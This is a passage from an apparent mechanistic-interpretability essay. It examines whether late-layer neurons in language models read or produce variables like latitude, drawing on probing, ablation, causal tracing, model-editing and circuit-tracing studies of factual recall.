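Neuron C averages the two coordinates, so the remainder has no effect on it. The latitude part halves C's activation and accounts for the whole rise in loss from 0.2 to 0.4. When we ablate C itself, the entire effect reaches the output directly. Path patching distinguishes the two neurons, although the retrained probes scored 0.8 for both.

But the split depends on the probe. The filter $(0.8, 0)$ predicts equally well on the intact network, but with this filter the latitude part of P1's ablation is $(-a, -a)$. That would silence C and raise the loss to 1.0, more than the real ablation does, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with several probes and check that the answer is stable. Path patching also can't distinguish an amplifier from a neuron that first computes latitude, because both act through the latitude direction.

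Measuring only the next token can miss some uses of stored information. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) separates a numerical subspace in the late layers of a Ministral model into nine dimensions that affect the digit the model is about to write and 23 that don't. Replacing the number encoded in the 23 dimensions left that digit almost unchanged but reversed the model's preference for the digit after it. A path-patching experiment that measured only the current digit would have found almost no effect.

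### The argument for upstream storage

The case that late neurons read latitude from earlier layers usually rests on three premises:

1. Neurons in late layers correlate with latitude.
2. A new probe still decodes latitude after we ablate them.
3. Ablating them raises the loss.

The conclusion is that these neurons read a variable that earlier layers wrote. This may well be true of the neurons Gurnee and Tegmark found, but the premises support it less than they seem to.

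In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, it is easy to find one whose activation correlates strongly with a given quantity. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* looked for neurons that track the size of a number in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The best neuron in each model had a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out data. These correlations don't show which neurons the model depends on. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons within selected attention heads by how informative their activations were, and again by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of five models.

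A null result, in which the retrained probe's score holds after ablation, is informative only if a producer would probably have given a different result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score would hold in 98% of cases for a consumer and in 90% of cases for a producer in a late layer, where duplicates and a flat probe curve hide most effects. If we start out undecided, the null result raises the probability of "consumer" from 50% to 52%. If the score would hold in only 20% of cases for a producer, the same result raises it to 83%. Researchers can estimate the real percentages by applying the procedure to known producers that they have built into a small model.

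A neuron can have a large effect on answers about a variable without encoding that variable. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied how three Qwen3 models choose a number when many answers are valid. Zeroing one neuron raised the share of replies that were "17" from 2% to 77% in one model and from 15% to 95% in another. The same test on 100 random neurons with output weights of similar length, though not necessarily similar activations, raised the share by at most 0.3 percentage points. A neuron that only suppressed the token "17" could produce this large and specific effect without reading any numerical quantity.

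Even if all three premises hold, they mainly support the claim that latitude is not stored only in these neurons, since a probe can decode it without them. The claim that latitude is instead stored in the weights of earlier MLP blocks needs more evidence. What the probe decodes could also come from the token embeddings, from attention blocks that copied it from other tokens, or from late neurons outside the ablated set. The probe might also assemble latitude from other facts about the place.

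Experiments that leave the earlier layers intact can't settle where the information is stored. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds late-layer neurons that respond to arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. Keeping about 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer, with the other late MLP neurons set to their means, almost restored normal performance on addition and subtraction. Ablating these neurons sharply reduced performance. The paper calls them necessary and sufficient *within the late-layer MLPs*. That qualification matters because the attention blocks and earlier layers kept working throughout and could have supplied all the information these neurons needed.

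A better argument would start by showing that the late neurons read latitude. If shifting the incoming stream along latitude's pattern changes a neuron's activation, and realistic shifts between real places have the same effect, the neuron responds to a signal that is already there. Because the layers run in order, something upstream must have supplied that signal. The retrained probe would then only need to check whether the neurons also supply latitude to later layers.

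### What a search for the producers would have to show

Showing that latitude came from upstream doesn't tell us which components wrote it. To find out, we have to ablate earlier components and see which ablations make a retrained probe worse at predicting latitude. For the space neurons in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, this probe should read the residual stream at the input of the layer 20 MLP block, because those neurons receive that input.

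In a convincing result, ablating 200 neurons in layers 5 to 12 might lower the retrained score at that point from 0.88 to 0.70, while ablating random sets of similar strength would lower it only to 0.86. The drop of 0.18 would be 46% of what the layers add to the embeddings' score. New probes for the languages and populations of the same places would lose much less, so the damage would not be just a failure to recognise names. The effect would also appear on places not used to choose the 200 neurons.

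The search should also connect the early neurons to the late ones. When we ablate the early set, the late neurons' activations should follow latitude less closely. If we then restore the missing latitude at the input of layer 20, their activations and the model's predictions about "Europe" should recover. Without this test, we can't rule out that the early neurons produce latitude that the late neurons don't use.

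Such a search could also show that no small set of neurons is responsible. If every early block contributes a little and no group of 200 neurons stands out, it may be most accurate to say that the weights store latitude across a range of layers.

### Evidence from factual recall

The latitude of a place is a fact about it, and Gurnee and Tegmark expected the components that construct latitude to be similar or identical to those that recall other facts. Research on factual recall had already located some of these components in older models.

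In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and restored one internal state at a time to its original value to see which states brought back the right answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The effect of restoring only the output of MLP blocks at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks.

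In an early test of paths, Meng and colleagues also restored a state while freezing the MLP blocks at the same token in their corrupted condition. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, so their earlier effect had depended on later MLP blocks. From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

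In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) came closer to a test for producers. They used the model's output matrix to turn the residual stream at the last subject token into a ranking of words. The *attributes rate* is the share of the top 50 words, not counting common ones, that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, it rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average embedding of the subject's tokens.

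They then set the updates from ten consecutive MLP blocks at this token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP blocks reduced the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that early MLPs make attributes readable, and the argument about latitude lacks a positive result of this kind. But the output matrix is a frozen readout, so a new probe might have found some of the missing attributes in other directions. Zeroing ten blocks can also disturb much else in the stream.

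Geva and colleagues also traced how the attribute reaches the output. In 68.2% of prompts, the top word in an attention update to the last token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Before that step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. For 30.2% of these attention updates in GPT-2, they found a head whose weights already linked the subject to the answer. The weights that store a fact can therefore include attention weights as well as early MLP weights.

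### Where a fact can be changed

If a layer stores a fact, we might expect it to be the best place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, rewrites one fact by modifying the weights of a single MLP block, which they chose using causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the tracing results predict where edits succeed.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact at several layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

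ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in its success to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

An edit in one layer may override information that other layers accumulate, so many layers could store a fact even if only some do. Causal tracing would then show which states carry the fact in the intact model, while editing would show where new weights can change the answer. For example, if editing layer 6 made the model place Oslo in the tropics, that wouldn't show that layer 6 had held the original latitude. Similarly, the layer where a probe reads a variable best can differ from the layer where deleting the variable's direction does the most harm.

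### What later work changes

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) makes a single storage site less plausible because it identifies four mechanisms whose contributions add up to produce the answer. When the question is about an athlete's sport, some attention heads extract the sport from the athlete's name. Others promote many sports because the question is about a sport, and mixed heads do both.

Early MLPs may not always be the main source. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on models from several families. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B showed the familiar pattern of strong effects in early MLP blocks. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model, the strongest effects were in early attention blocks. The DeepSeek model is a distilled version of Qwen, so the two are not independent examples.

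In both Qwen-based models, restoring early attention had a large effect, but severing it had little. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing hadn't suppressed attention enough. Redundancy would also explain this pattern, as when either of two neurons is enough on its own. Choe and colleagues then tried a stronger intervention, zeroing the updates from five consecutive layers at a time, and the results again implicated attention.

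The importance of early attention may also have little to do with storing facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a similar early effect in GPT-J and attributed it to attention assembling the tokens of a name. That would fit the early MLP neurons for single entities that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. Attention could assemble "Barack Obama" from its tokens before an MLP neuron responds to the whole name. Retraining probes after ablating each kind of block would help test this. Ablating attention should make the whole name harder to decode, while ablating the MLPs should mainly make facts about the entity harder to decode.

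*Darkness Visible* (2026) added up the contributions of neurons in GPT-2's final MLP block on 160 factual prompts. The block mostly amplified answers that the context had already narrowed down, and its success rate was only 11% even for the most constrained prompts. The paper concludes that this block routes predictions rather than retrieving facts. This supports a division of labour between middle and late layers, but the result doesn't apply directly to the space neurons, because layer 20 of 32 is too far from the end.

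The closest recent evidence about single neurons comes from *circuit tracing*, which estimates how a model's components influence one another as the model produces an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In a test on subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when the other MLP neurons were set to their mean activations.

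Their method multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient, an estimate of how strongly the output responds to that neuron. They compute the gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that fit the current input. Because the method measures contributions in the intact model, it can credit both of two duplicate producers, even though ablating either one alone might have no effect. It can also credit neurons that the model could do without.

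Arora and colleagues also estimate the total and direct effects of one neuron on another, where the direct effect excludes paths through other MLP neurons. Circuits based on direct effects reproduced the model's behaviour better than those based on total effects.

To study a fact that takes two steps, they asked the instruction-tuned model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons, and they grouped 23 with informative descriptions into six clusters. With layers numbered from 0 to 31, the clusters lie as follows:

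| Cluster | Layers of its neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| The concept of a state | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| The concept of a capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say "Austin" | 30, 31 |

Multiplying a cluster's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in the way the cluster's label suggests, for every cluster except the one for the concept of a state. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

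The order of the clusters fits the idea that early neurons identify a place and late neurons turn the model's information into a particular word. But the labels come from automatic descriptions and manual selection, and the interventions test behaviour rather than decoding. The two Texas neurons, in layers 6 and 21, follow the same variable, but Arora and colleagues changed them together, which leaves open whether the later neuron reads "Texas" from what the earlier one writes or each responds to separate evidence. Ablating only the earlier neuron, training a new probe on the state at the input of layer 21 and recording the later neuron's activation would help distinguish these possibilities.
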